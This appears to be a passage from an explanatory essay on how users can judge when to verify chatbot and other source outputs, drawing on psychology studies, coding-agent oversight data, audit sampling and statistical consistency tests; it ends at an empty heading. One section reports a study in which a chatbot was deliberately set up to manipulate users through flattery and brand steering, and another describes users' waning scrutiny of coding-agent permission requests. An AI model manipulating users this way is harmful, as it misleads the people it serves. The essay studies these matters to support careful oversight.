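Some designers try to make people more careful by having them pause before they can accept an answer. Psychologists call these devices cognitive forcing functions. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces them to medicine and aviation, where they include checklists and a rule that doctors must consider an alternative before accepting a diagnosis. With AI, the software may delay the answer, ask users why it might be wrong, or make them commit to their own answer first.

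Committing to an answer before seeing the source's can help because any disagreement then serves as a rough warning that the source may be wrong. Suppose that on multiple-choice questions with four options, the source is right 95% of the time, the user is right 60% of the time, and their errors are unrelated. When the two agree, the chance that the source is wrong falls from 5% to about 1%. When they disagree, it rises to about 10%. With the $2.50 check, an answer that matches the user's is worth checking only if more than about $270 depends on it, while one that differs is worth checking above about $31.

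Guessing before seeing the source's answer helps only if users know something about the subject and make different mistakes from the source. People who have no idea what vehicle a film character drives gain nothing by guessing first. On puzzles like the bat and ball, a user may commit to the obvious wrong answer and then find that the chatbot agrees. Users also have to produce an answer every time, including the 95% of cases when the source was right.

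Forcing people to think has mixed results. Buçinca and colleagues found that it made people accept fewer wrong AI suggestions, but according to Vasconcelos and colleagues' summary, it also made them accept fewer right ones. People did best with the designs they liked and trusted least. If a pause makes people reject right and wrong answers alike, it does more harm as the source improves, just as general scepticism does.

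*AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2026) describes another study, in which three forcing methods failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations on 373 people judging the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent. According to the paper, the methods failed especially with people who don't enjoy effortful thinking. These people may most need a push to check, but they can pause without thinking hard.

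Poonsiriwong and colleagues compared a plain warning with one that required a written response. They built a browser tool that monitors a chatbot conversation and uses an animated dog to warn the user about manipulation, such as flattery or favouring a brand. In their experiment, 150 people planned a trip and researched a work presentation with a chatbot set up to steer some of their decisions. Participants followed 71.7% of the steered recommendations without the tool and 53.7% when it warned them at the moment of manipulation. When they also had to write a response, they followed 63.0%, which did not differ significantly from either of the other results. Briefing people about manipulation beforehand did not significantly reduce compliance, with or without forced responses.

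With about 30 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect, so it doesn't show that the written response made the warning worse. It suggests that extra effort adds little once people know where to look. The plain warning pointed to a particular passage and made users think that only that passage was more likely to be wrong. A forced pause delays accepting every answer equally, so users still have to work out which ones to doubt.

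## How experience with a source changes checking

To decide whether a check is worth the effort, a user needs some idea of how often the source is wrong, and most people get that idea from using it. This works well when errors become obvious without checking, as when a cook follows a bad recipe and then tastes the food. But someone who copies a wrong date from a chatbot into a report may never learn of the mistake, and will then remember the chatbot as having been right.

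### Why hidden errors make a source look better

Suppose a user takes 200 outputs from a source with a 5% error rate and checks 20 of them at random. Ten of the 200 are wrong, and on average the user finds one of the ten. If the user counts the 180 unchecked outputs as right, they will estimate the error rate at one in 200, or 0.5%, a tenth of the true rate.

This is a problem of selective feedback, where the user learns the truth about only some outputs. Longer experience doesn't solve it. After 2,000 outputs, a user who still checks one in ten will have found about ten of the 100 errors, and the error rate will still seem to be 0.5%. The apparent rate is the true rate multiplied by the share of outputs checked, so it falls when the user checks less. A user who finds 0.5% reassuring and cuts back to checking one in 50 will eventually see an apparent rate of 0.1%, and may cut back again.

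The mistake can be expensive. In the earlier example of a chatbot with a 5% error rate, a $2.50 check was worthwhile when more than $62.50 was at stake. A user who believes the rate is 0.5% will check only when more than $625 is at stake, so they will accept a $300 answer unchecked, even though the check would save $12 on average.

People notice some errors without checking, but they learn about the source from these errors only if they blame the source. For example, the Post Office's Horizon accounting software showed false shortfalls in branch accounts, and the Post Office blamed the postmasters. Similarly, a driver who arrives late may blame the traffic rather than the navigator's route.

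Selective feedback can also keep people from relying on a good source. People who reject a correct output without checking it never find out that it was right, and those who give up on chatbots after a few bad answers get no evidence that could change their minds, even if chatbots improve.

### Learning an error rate from checks

A user can estimate a source's error rate by counting only the outputs they have checked. One error in 20 random checks suggests an error rate of about 5%, however many other outputs the user has accepted without checking. An unchecked output looks the same to the user whether it is right or wrong, so by Bayes' rule it should not change their estimate.

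Twenty checks are not many, so the user should combine them with anything they knew before. A simple way is to treat earlier knowledge as imaginary checks. Suppose a user has read that similar chatbots get 10% of such questions wrong, and gives this as much weight as 20 checks of their own. They start with two imaginary errors in 20 checks. After they find one real error in 20 real checks, their estimate is 3/40, or 7.5%. If they find no errors in the next 60 checks, it falls to 3/100, or 3%.

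A user who has found no errors can use the statistical rule of three to estimate how high the source's error rate could still be. If *n* random checks find no errors, the error rate is below about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. Sixty clean checks therefore put the rate below about 5%.

The rule comes from the chance that *n* random checks all come up clean, which is (1 − *p*)ⁿ if the error rate is *p*. With a 5% error rate and 60 checks, this is 0.95⁶⁰, or 0.046, so a source that is wrong at least 5% of the time would pass all 60 checks less than one time in 20. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives the limit for any number of checks. Since ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small, the limit is *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

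| Random checks, all clean | Limit by the rule of three | Exact limit |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30% | 26% |
| 20 | 15% | 14% |
| 60 | 5% | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1% | 1.0% |

These limits are worst cases, not estimates. The 95% is how often the method gives a limit that holds, so it doesn't mean this source has a 95% chance of being below 5%. Failing the test is weak evidence that a source is bad, because a source with a 1% error rate will show at least one error in 60 checks almost half the time. One error in 60 raises the limit to just under 8%. At ten minutes a check, showing that a source is wrong less than 1% of the time takes 50 hours, even if no check finds an error.

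All of this assumes that the user picks outputs at random, but most people check what looks odd or what is easy to look up. In the earlier example of 100 answers with ten errors, four of the ten odd-looking answers were wrong, so a user who checked only those would estimate the error rate at 40% instead of 10%. Someone who checks whatever is quickest to look up will probably underestimate the error rate, since a chatbot is likely to do best on well-documented facts.

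How much a clean record shows also depends on how many errors the checks catch. If each check catches only 80% of errors, 60 clean checks put the upper limit on the source's error rate at about 6%. If the checks would miss every error, a clean record is no evidence of accuracy.

A track record can also go out of date. When a developer replaces the model behind a chatbot, the user's old checks were of a different system, even if the name and the page look the same. A new model often resembles the old one, so the old checks are still some evidence, but the user should give them less weight, perhaps by counting 60 of them as 20. Old checks are also weaker evidence about a new kind of question, even when the model hasn't changed. If 50 of the 60 clean checks were of recipes and ten were of medicine doses, only those ten count for doses, and the upper limit on the error rate for doses is 26%.

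### The fuel-gauge problem

A user who counts unchecked outputs as right is using the source to test itself. Briesen's *Reliabilism, Bootstrapping, and Epistemic Circularity* discusses a pure case of this, which the philosopher Jonathan Vogel described in 2000. Roxanne drives a car with a reliable fuel gauge, but she has no opinion on whether it is reliable and never looks into the tank. When the gauge reads "full", for example, she believes both that it reads "full" and that the tank is full, so she concludes that the gauge was right this time. After many such readings, she concludes that the gauge is reliable.

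Roxanne seems to have learned nothing about the gauge, since one stuck on "full" would have got the same perfect score. Philosophers call her reasoning bootstrapping, and it is hard to say which step is wrong. Vogel used the case against reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process and the person has no reason to doubt it. Roxanne's eyesight and her gauge are both reliable, so reliabilism implies that she is justified each time in believing both what the gauge reads and how full the tank is. It follows from those two beliefs that the gauge was right that time, and generalising from many cases is normally good reasoning.

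An obvious reply is that Roxanne needs some other reason to trust the gauge before she can believe what it shows. Cohen (2010), in *Bootstrapping, Defeasible Reasoning, and A Priori Justification*, applies this requirement to the senses. It seems reasonable that people can't justifiably believe what they see without already having reason to think perception is reliable, and that they can find out whether it is reliable only by using it. If both are true, nobody can justifiably believe anything they see. To avoid this conclusion, Cohen argues that people have some justification for trusting perception before they have any experience of how well it works. That is easier to accept for eyesight than for a fuel gauge or a chatbot.

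Reliabilists have two other ways to reply, according to Briesen. They can accept that their theory allows bootstrapping and argue that bootstrapping isn't as bad as it looks, though every version of this argument so far has run into problems. Or they can deny that the theory allows it. They might say that the process that has to be reliable is Roxanne's whole method of testing, and that a method that rates every gauge as perfectly accurate is not a reliable way to find accurate ones.

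Some philosophers instead separate entitlement from justification. Roxanne may be entitled to use the gauge without first proving that it works, but using it doesn't justify her in believing it is reliable. This fits everyday life quite well, because nobody can test every source before using it. People can reasonably accept a source's outputs on trust as long as they don't later count those outputs as evidence that the source is reliable.

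Whichever reply is right, Roxanne has no evidence that could distinguish a working gauge from a faulty one. She could get some by filling the tank and comparing the amount on the pump's display with the gauge. The readings alone could also help if she knows how a working gauge should behave. If the needle still points to "full" after 400 miles, the gauge is faulty, and if it has fallen by about the expected amount, the gauge has passed a test it could have failed. Similarly, a chatbot user can look for contradictions between answers. But a user who asks the chatbot whether its last answer was right, and counts each "yes" as a success, is doing something close to what Roxanne does.

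### What people learn when a source fails

Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010), in *Misuse of automation*, describe two feedback loops behind complacency. When a system keeps being right, its operators trust it more and put less effort into checking. If nothing bad happens when they skip a check, they become more likely to skip the next one. A failure they notice has the opposite effect.

In one experiment, 88 engineering students ran a simulated spacecraft life-support system. They first learned to diagnose faults by themselves. They then got an automated aid that diagnosed each fault, and they could check its diagnosis by calling up data such as tank levels and flow rates. The researchers warned all the students that the aid was not perfect and told them always to check it. At the end of the session, the aid made a wrong diagnosis. Half of the students had already seen it make one at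 the start.

Nine of the 44 students who had never seen the aid fail followed the wrong diagnosis, compared with two of the 44 who had seen it fail. One early failure also lowered trust. Even after 15 correct diagnoses in a row, students who had seen a failure trusted the aid less than those who hadn't.

Less evidence supported the idea that success gradually makes people careless. Students who had seen 20 correct diagnoses were no more likely to follow the wrong one than students who had seen five. Over two hours, students who had seen no failure looked at 92.0% of the data they needed for a full check, compared with 97.4% for those who had seen one. Neither figure fell significantly during that time. But these students had just received a warning and knew researchers were watching them, so months of unsupervised work might have a different effect.

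Some people went on checking without paying attention. Of the 11 students who followed the wrong diagnosis, five had called up all the data that contradicted it, but four of those five seemed to have taken in little of what they saw. A person can therefore keep checking out of habit, and look careful in a log of their clicks, after they have stopped catching errors.

Experiencing a failure can also teach people to watch only for that kind of failure. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, trained 24 people on a similar task. During training, some experienced faults for which the system raised no alarm, while the others only heard that failures might occur. The first group relied less on the alarms afterwards and overlooked fewer faults. But they did not check the system's diagnoses any more than the others did, and they followed wrong ones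 just as often.

Parasuraman and Manzey's review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, found complacency in experts as well as beginners and concluded that simple practice does not overcome it. This would make sense if most outputs people see during practice are either right or never checked.

People may also react too strongly to errors they see. Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023), in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, studied this with a betting game. A simulated AI answered 60 questions about invented facts and gave a confidence score with each answer. Participants judged whether the answer was right, bet up to ten cents on their judgement, and then learned the truth. For one group, the confidence scores were a good guide throughout. For another group, the scores were similar except that the 11th to 15th answers were all wrong but had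 high confidence scores.

The group that saw the five confident errors bet 5 cents on average, compared with 7 cents in the other group, and judged the AI's answers correctly 78% of the time, compared with 89%. In a follow-up that varied the number of confident errors, a single error had no clear effect on bets, while three did. People who had seen five recovered most of their judgement by the last 20 questions, judging 90% of answers correctly, compared with 92% for people who had seen none. But they still bet only 5.3 cents, compared with 6.8, and earned less because they hesitated to act on their judgement.

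Distrust also spread from one subject to another. When the confident errors were all in mathematics or all in trivia, bets on that subject fell by 0.94 cents and bets on the other fell by 0.53 cents. Some carryover is reasonable when the same system answers both kinds of question. Bahner and colleagues' trainees, by contrast, learned to doubt the alarms but not the diagnoses.

In the betting game, people saw the truth after every answer. In *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (2021), people also got feedback. Their trust in an AI generally rose as they saw it do well, but dropped after they had trusted it on a task where it did worse than they would have alone. If people respond this strongly to errors they see and not at all to errors they don't, two equally accurate sources can get very different reputations. For example, a navigation app that leads drivers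 to locked gates will seem worse than a chatbot that gets as many dates wrong without users noticing.

Noticing a wrong output doesn't always make people doubt the source. In later experiments, LaCour and colleagues made the rigged calculator's errors much larger, adding 120% to some answers, so that 1,994 minus 1,942 came out as 114. Of the 87 students who used it for this problem, 53 re-entered the calculation or overrode the answer, but only 16 of 110 did so for 6,766 divided by 12. A negative answer for −9 times −7 made 42 of 72 users suspicious, and an answer of 3.45 for 0.5 times 0.9 made 26 of 99 suspicious. Students noticed more of the inflated answers when the problems were about everyday things, such as a grandmother's age. Students who were better with numbers also noticed more, though they used the calculator just as often. In another experiment, the chance to win a gift card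 improved students' math scores but did not make them more suspicious.

Students who became suspicious of the rigged calculator used it about as often on the next problems as those who didn't. At the end of the experiment with small errors, only four of the 120 students with a rigged calculator said they had suspected it, and even with large errors, fewer than half did. Many of those who re-entered a sum may have suspected their own typing. That is a sensible guess for people who have used working calculators for years, because typing errors are far more common than faulty calculators. Blaming their own input would be a poor guess with a chatbot, which can give a wrong answer to a perfectly worded question.

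### Months of working with AI

Much of the evidence on how people supervise AI over months comes from coding agents, AI systems that write and run programs with some independence. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) studied users of the company's agent, Claude Code, which by default asked for approval before each action. According to The Decoder, new users let it work without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But Anthropic reported that experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people who had used it about ten times.

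These figures may mean that experienced users stop approving every step and instead watch the work, stepping in when something looks wrong. That could be a better use of their attention. But users who have turned off approvals can only stop an action by interrupting, so interruptions might rise even if supervision got no better. Anthropic notes that some of the growth in automatic approval may just reflect people adjusting the default settings to their taste. Experienced users may also set more ambitious tasks, and people who had bad experiences may have left before their 750th session. The figures don't show whether experienced users catch more of the agent's errors.

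Interruptions are only a small part of how people supervise these agents. *SWE-chat* (2026), an independent collection of coding sessions, found that Claude Code users interrupted 3.5% to 5.2% of turns but pushed back after about 46% of prompts, usually by asking for a correction once the agent had finished. They pushed back about as often when they left all of the coding to the agent. Some of the corrections may have been changes of mind. Programmers can also see that something is wrong when a program crashes, while someone who asks a chatbot to summarize a report gets no such feedback.

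Constant requests for approval seem to wear people down. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission requests, and that paid testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. In a survey of developers, *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), those who found monitoring and interruptions more demanding were also more likely to say they approved code they did not fully understand. When asked what would make them give agents more autonomy, 59% of responses mentioned limits on what the agent could do, a clear view of its actions or a way to undo them. Being able to undo actions limits the harm from errors that people miss.

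Long use of AI might also weaken the skills people need to check it. Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, followed 67 people over four weeks. In each of three sessions, participants judged whether news headlines with pictures were real or fake, discussed them with a chatbot built on GPT-4o that could search the web, and judged them again. They then judged new items without help. Using the chatbot raised their accuracy by about 21 percentage points, but their accuracy on the new items was 15.3 points lower in the last session than in the first. They became worse at spotting fake items and stayed about as good at recognising real ones.

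People's accuracy at judging news just after using the chatbot fell by 15.3 points between the first session and the last. *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news*, an MIT article by Conner-Simons, incorrectly describes this as a decline from before the study started. Accuracy at the start of each session, before people had used the chatbot that day, fell by only 6.8 points over the four weeks, which could have been chance. Rani and colleagues suggest that people became dependent on the chatbot for a short time after using it, or were tired. The study had no comparison group that judged news for four weeks without AI, so boredom with the task could also explain part of the decline.

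People did not seem to learn much from the chatbot, though. According to Conner-Simons, about a quarter of participants felt they were getting better at spotting fakes while their performance declined. The way the chatbot talked may have mattered. Participants whose chatbot asked more guiding questions tended to be better at spotting fakes before they got help, and those whose chatbot gave away the answer at the start tended to be worse. These correlations were exploratory, and people who were already good at the task may have prompted the chatbot to ask more questions.

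The study could not show whether people learn to catch a chatbot's errors, because the researchers had removed the six of 55 items that the chatbot got wrong. Participants changed their minds in 81% of the conversations they began with a wrong answer, and they were right to, because the chatbot was correct on all the remaining items. Over four weeks they had no reason to doubt it, so the experience could not prepare them for a source that is sometimes wrong.

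## How auditors and data analysts test figures before using them

Like a chatbot that never expresses uncertainty, a company's ledger doesn't indicate which entries might be wrong. Auditors therefore decide before testing how large an error must be to matter, where errors are likely and how many entries to test. Data analysts often have only a published table or paper, without the records behind it, but they can still test whether its figures are possible.

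Auditors in most countries follow the International Standards on Auditing (ISAs) or a national version of them. The board that writes these standards, the IAASB (2026), proposed new versions of three of them in August 2026, including those on evidence and on comparing figures with expectations. IAASB's *Summary Work Plan for 2024-2027* (2026) gives late 2027 as the target for the final versions, so the current ones still apply. Auditors of US listed companies follow separate standards set by the American audit regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB).

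### Deciding which errors matter

An auditor checking a furniture wholesaler whose ledger shows that customers owe it £2,000,000 begins by setting materiality, the size above which an error could change a reader's decision. A bank considering a loan to the wholesaler would ignore a £50 error in this figure but not a £500,000 one. ISA 320, the international standard on materiality, leaves the amount to the auditor's judgement but mentions 5% of pre-tax profit as a possible figure, which would be £130,000 if the wholesaler made £2.6 million before tax. EEA Grants' *Sampling Guidance* (2021) gives auditors of European grant programmes less freedom, recommending a limit of no more than 2% of the money spent.

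Errors that are too small to matter separately can add up to one that does, and the auditor will probably miss some. The auditor therefore uses a stricter limit in each test. The Financial Reporting Council (FRC), the British audit regulator, calls this limit the tolerable misstatement in its sampling standard, *ISA (UK) 530* (2025), which is a version of the international standard. For the customers' debts, the auditor might set it at £100,000.

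The auditor then ranks the accounts by risk. The bank balance is easy to confirm with the bank. The value of unsold furniture is riskier, because it depends on someone's opinion of what old stock will fetch. Customers' debts are riskier still if the sales manager's bonus depends on sales. Under the PCAOB's *AS 1105*, the US standard on evidence, auditors need more evidence where the risk is higher, and they can't make up for poor evidence by collecting more of the same kind.

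### Estimating first and recalculating

Before looking closely at the recorded debts, the auditor works out what they should be. If the wholesaler sells £12 million of furniture a year and customers take 60 days to pay on average, they should owe £12 million × 60/365, or about £1.97 million. The ledger's £2 million is close to this. If it showed £2.6 million, the auditor would want to know whether customers had started paying late or some of the sales had never happened. ISA 520, the international standard on these comparisons, requires the auditor to decide how large a difference to accept without investigating.

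The estimate has to come first because people shift their estimates towards a figure they have already seen. In a 1982 experiment, William Kinney and Wilfred Uecker found that auditors who had seen a company's unaudited figure accepted a range of values that was shifted towards it. An auditor who starts from £2.6 million can easily think of a few slow-paying customers, assume 79 days to payment instead of 60, and arrive at £2.6 million.

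An expectation can also be wrong because the figures behind it are wrong. If fictitious sales have inflated the £12 million, they inflate the expected debts as well, so it is better for the auditor to estimate sales from another source, such as delivery records. The FRC's *Thematic Review Audit Sampling* compared the methods of seven large British firms. The firms generally treated a successful comparison of this kind as giving 40% to 60% confidence in a balance, and an auditor could claim 60% only if the recorded figure was very close to the expected one.

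Recalculation is a simpler test, in which the auditor adds up the customers' balances and multiplies quantities by prices on the invoices. Software can do this for every entry, and the PCAOB's standard gives automation as one reason to test a whole account instead of a sample. But recalculation finds only arithmetic errors, so an invoice that correctly totals 40 tables at £250 each as £10,000 would pass even if the tables didn't exist.

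The auditor can also ask company staff about the tables. Their answers may be useful, but under the same standard they are not sufficient evidence by themselves.

### Tracing entries in both directions

To find out whether a recorded sale of 40 tables happened, the auditor starts from the ledger entry and looks for the customer's order, a signed delivery note and, if the customer has paid since, the payment. Auditors call this vouching. If the documents don't exist, the sale may not have happened, in which case the ledger overstates what customers owe.

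Tracing goes the other way. The auditor picks delivery notes from the warehouse and looks for each one in the ledger. If a delivery has no entry, the ledger leaves out a sale and understates what customers owe.

Each test misses errors that the other can find. An auditor who vouches every ledger entry will miss a delivery that nobody recorded, because it isn't in the ledger, while one who traces every genuine delivery note will miss an invoice for furniture that nobody delivered. For this reason, the PCAOB's standard makes the relevance of evidence depend partly on whether the auditor is testing for overstatement or understatement.

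Auditors choose the direction of the test according to which error is more likely. A company that wants a loan has a motive to overstate what customers owe it, so vouching matters most for those debts. It also has a motive to understate what it owes suppliers. Vouching recorded bills does little to find missing ones, so auditors look instead at payments the company made after year-end. If it paid in January for timber that arrived in December, the bill belongs in December's debts.

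Documents can be false too. The US standard does not require auditors to be experts in spotting forgeries, but it ranks evidence by how hard it would be for the company to distort. Evidence from a knowledgeable outsider is generally more reliable than the company's own, evidence the auditor obtains directly is better than evidence obtained indirectly, and an original is better than a copy.

### Testing a report from the company's own system

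The wholesaler's auditor probably starts from a computer report of unpaid invoices, which may be wrong. For example, someone may have run it with a filter that leaves out disputed invoices, and nothing on the page would show this. The PCAOB's standard requires auditors to test the accuracy and completeness of such a report, or to test the controls that are supposed to ensure them. The auditor tests accuracy by comparing lines in the report with the invoices, and completeness by picking invoices from the files and looking for them in the report.

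Auditors often do too little to test company data before relying on it. The PCAOB's *Inspection Observations Related to Auditor Use of Data and Reports* (2024) reports that 17% of the deficiencies American inspectors identified in 2021 and 2022 involved insufficient testing of the accuracy and completeness of company data or the controls over it. In Britain, the FRC found that some auditors confused testing a report with testing the balance in it. In its example, an auditor needs to test 15 items to check that a report is complete but 40 to check the balance. Some teams tested only the smaller number and drew conclusions about both.

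Many firms allow auditors to test a report by comparing a sample of its lines with the system that produced it. A match shows that the report is a faithful copy, but the system may still be wrong. A printed list of shortfalls from the Post Office's Horizon software could have matched Horizon because the false shortfalls were in Horizon itself. Someone had to compare the figures with cash or records from outside the system to catch the false shortfalls.

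Outside records can also change before they reach the auditor. For example, a company can easily edit a bank statement that it forwards as a spreadsheet. A new US rule covers such files for financial years that begin on or after 15 December 2025. It requires auditors to find out where the company got the information and how the company handled it, and to test either the information for changes or the company's controls over it (PCAOB, 2025).

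### Drawing a sample pound by pound

When a wholesaler has too many invoices to check them all, auditors usually start with the ones they would want to see anyway, such as very large or suspicious ones. This is a sensible way to find errors, but the PCAOB's standard forbids auditors to project the results to the rest of the account.

For a conclusion about the rest, the auditor needs a sample in which every item has a chance of selection. A common method is monetary-unit sampling, which treats the balance as a row of two million separate pounds and selects pounds instead of invoices. Assume for simplicity that the auditor has set no invoices aside, wants 95% confidence and expects to find no errors. The sample size is then

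3.0 × £2,000,000 / £100,000 = 60 items,

or one for every £33,333. The auditor picks a random starting point in the first £33,333, say the 12,000th pound, and examines the invoice that contains it. The next invoices are the ones that contain the 45,333rd pound, the 78,666th, and so on. A £1,000 invoice has a 3% chance of selection, and one of £33,333 or more is certain to be included.

The 3.0 is the same number as in the rule of three. If all 60 invoices are right, the auditor can be 95% confident that the ledger overstates the debts by less than £100,000, which is 5% of the balance.

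The sample size depends on the ratio of the balance to the tolerable error, not on the number of invoices. The FRC asked each of the seven firms how many items it would test in a £31.5 million balance with a tolerable error of £1.2 million, a high risk of error and no other evidence. The answers ranged from 71 to 79, and the formula gives 79.

When the risk is lower, firms accept less confidence and use a number smaller than 3.0. The table applies the FRC's summary of the firms' requirements to the wholesaler's £2 million.

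| Risk of error in the balance | Confidence that firms generally require | Approximate number of items |
|---|---|---|
| Significant | 90–95% | 46–60 |
| High | 80–90% | 32–46 |
| Medium | 70% | 24 |
| Low | 33–50% | 8–14 |

These are totals for all the evidence, so an auditor who has already tested the company's controls can take a smaller sample, but it is difficult to work out how much smaller. In one of the FRC's illustrations, an auditor who needs 90% confidence gets 60% from testing controls and 30% from the sample. Adding the percentages is right only if the two tests would never catch the same error. If they catch errors independently, together they miss 28% of them (40% × 70%), and the auditor has 72% confidence. To reach 90%, the sample would have to supply 75%, which in the wholesaler's case means about 28 items instead of seven. The FRC's inspectors found that several teams had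 overestimated their other evidence and tested too few items, usually without recording their reasons.

Monetary-unit sampling is much better at finding overstatement than understatement. If a clerk records a £10,000 sale as £1,000, its chance of selection falls from 30% to 3%, and if the clerk forgets to record it, the chance is zero. To find missing sales, the auditor still has to start from the delivery notes.

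Auditors do not have to use statistics. PCAOB's *AS 2315* accepts samples chosen by judgement, and the international standard also allows "haphazard" selection, in which the auditor picks items without a system but tries to avoid bias. The FRC found that some teams had recorded haphazard selection as random. People who pick by hand may avoid items that are hard to find, so the error rate in their sample is a less reliable guide to the whole account. The EEA Grants guidance, however, calls for random selection even when the auditor doesn't use statistics to evaluate the results.

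### What one error changes

Suppose 59 of the 60 invoices are right, but the ledger records the other as £5,000 when the customer owes only £4,000. The error is 20% of the recorded amount. That invoice stands for £33,333 of the balance, so the auditor's best estimate is that the whole balance is too high by 20% of £33,333, or £6,667. This is far below the £100,000 limit.

The auditor still can't accept the balance on this evidence. With no errors, the 95% upper limit was 3.0 × £33,333, which is exactly the £100,000 the auditor could tolerate. One completely false invoice would raise the multiplier from 3.0 to 4.75. For an invoice that is 20% too high, the usual method adds 20% of that increase, which takes the limit above £100,000.

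| Result of the 60 checks | Best estimate of overstatement | Upper limit at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| No errors | £0 | £100,000 |
| One invoice 20% too high | £6,667 | £111,667 |
| One invoice completely false | £33,333 | £158,333 |

The sample was the smallest that could pass, so a single error would have made it fail. An auditor who expected one completely false invoice would have needed 4.75 × 20, or 95 items. A single error matters less in a larger sample. In McGraw Hill's *Sample Evaluation Table for 5 Percent Risk of Overreliance*, taken from the American accountants' sampling guide, one error in 150 items raises the upper limit on the error rate from 2.0% to 3.2%.

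The Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government, gives sample sizes in its audit manual for testing whether staff followed a rule, such as getting approval for each invoice (GAO, 2026). At 90% confidence and with a 5% limit on failures, an auditor can test 45 items and accept no failures, or test 78 and accept one. Under the manual, an auditor who planned to test 45 and finds a failure may not test another 33 and apply the limit for 78. Extending the sample only after a bad result gives the records a second chance to pass, so poor records will pass more often than the stated confidence implies.

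Under the FRC's version of the sampling standard, auditors can dismiss the error as a one-off only in "extremely rare circumstances", after extra work to show that it does not affect the rest of the balance. They must look for its cause, which may point to other errors. If the £1,000 is a discount that one branch failed to record, the auditor can examine all of that branch's invoices. The auditor can also ask the company to search for similar mistakes and correct them. If an invoice's documents are missing and no other test is suitable, the auditor must count that invoice as an error.

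### Tests that need only the published figures

An analyst reading someone else's table or paper usually has no invoices to check it against. A rough estimate is often the quickest test. Suppose a newspaper reports that people in a city of 500,000 throw away two billion disposable cups a year. That is 4,000 cups per person, or about 11 a day. An analyst who guessed one cup per person every two days would expect about 90 million a year and would suspect that someone had confused millions with billions.

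A rough estimate can't expose small errors, but simple upper and lower limits sometimes can. LaCour and colleagues' rigged calculator showed 648 for 6,766 divided by 12, and few students noticed. Rounding the problem to 7,000 divided by 10 gives 700, which makes 648 look plausible. But 6,000 divided by 12 is 500 and 7,200 divided by 12 is 600, so the right answer must lie between them. The calculator also showed 60 for 1,994 minus 1,942, which was even easier to catch because the answer has to end in 2.

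Published figures also have to agree with each other. If a study has 409 participants, of whom 212 are men and 187 are women, ten people are missing. There may be an innocent explanation, such as ten people not giving their sex. Percentages often add up to 99 or 101 because of rounding. A table can add up and still be wrong if an error in one row cancels an error in another, or if the author made up all the rows.

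#### Statcheck

The program Statcheck recalculates results in psychology papers. These papers often report a test statistic, its degrees of freedom (which reflect the sample size) and a p-value (the chance of a result at least as extreme if there were no real effect). The first two determine the third, so anyone can check it. A t statistic of 1.90 with 28 degrees of freedom gives a p-value of about 0.07. If a paper reports 0.04, at least one of the numbers is wrong. The error matters because psychologists usually treat a result as statistically significant only if the p-value is below 0.05.

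For *The Prevalence of Statistical Reporting Errors in Psychology* (2016), Michèle Nuijten and colleagues ran statcheck on more than 250,000 p-values from papers published in eight psychology journals between 1985 and 2013. They reported that about half of the papers had at least one p-value that didn't match its test statistic. In about one paper in eight, a mismatch may have changed whether the result counted as significant.

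Some of the errors statcheck flagged may have been false alarms. The psychologist Thomas Schmidt objected that it can flag p-values that researchers have correctly adjusted for multiple tests, and that it misses results in formats it can't read. The dispute became more heated in 2016, when a researcher posted automatic statcheck reports on about 50,000 papers to PubPeer, a website for comments on published research. The German Psychological Society complained that mistaken reports could harm authors' reputations.

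Nuijten and colleagues then compared statcheck with checks by hand. Depending on the settings and on how they treated adjusted results, it flagged between 85% and 100% of the inconsistent results and passed between 96% and 100% of the consistent ones. At the lower figures, if 100 of 1,000 results were inconsistent, statcheck would flag 85 of them and 36 of the 900 consistent ones, so about 30% of its flags would be wrong. That is accurate enough for choosing which results to check by hand, but not for accusing an author without that check.

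#### GRIM

The GRIM test needs even less information. Suppose 20 people each answer a question with a whole number from 1 to 7, and a paper reports an average of 3.47. The answers must add up to a whole number. A total of 69 gives an average of 3.45 and a total of 70 gives 3.50, so no set of 20 answers can average 3.47.

With 20 answers, averages move in steps of 0.05, so only 20 of the 100 possible two-digit decimal endings can occur. A wrong average with random decimals would fail the test 80% of the time. With 80 answers, it would fail only about 20% of the time, and with 100 or more, every average to two decimal places is possible and the test is useless. If each person's score is itself the average of several questions, the analyst has to count all the answers, so 20 people with five questions each give 100 answers, too many for the test to work.

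In *The GRIM Test*, Brown and Heathers (2017) applied the test to 260 recent psychology articles, but could check only 71. Of those, 36 had at least one average that seemed impossible, and 16 had more than one. They requested the data behind 21 articles and received nine sets. Each set confirmed at least one reporting error, and three of the articles needed extensive corrections.

The nine-out-of-nine result suggests that false alarms are rare, but Brown and Heathers could not check the other 12, and researchers who share their data may differ from those who don't. An impossible average can have an innocent cause. If one of the 20 people skipped the question, the other 19 answers could add up to 66 and average 3.47. The paper would then be wrong about how many people answered, but not about the average. Unusual rounding can also make an average fail the test. GRIM shows that the figures are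 inconsistent, but someone has to look at the data to find out why.

Allard discusses GRIMMER, a test by Jordan Anaya that extends the idea to standard deviations, which measure how spread out the answers are. If the answers are whole numbers, their squares are too, so the squares must add up to a whole number. A whole number and its square are either both odd or both even, so the total of the squares must be odd if the total of the answers is odd, and even if it is even. This rules out half of the remaining totals. If 20 answers average 3.45, their standard deviation can be 1.00 or 1.05, but nothing in between. GRIMMER revealed many impossible results in the work of Brian Wansink, a food researcher at Cornell University, and journals later retracted more than a dozen of his papers.

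All these tests are better at exposing errors than at confirming that figures are right. A forger who invents 20 answers and calculates their average correctly will pass GRIM, and so will an honest researcher who measured the wrong thing.

### How often audits fall short

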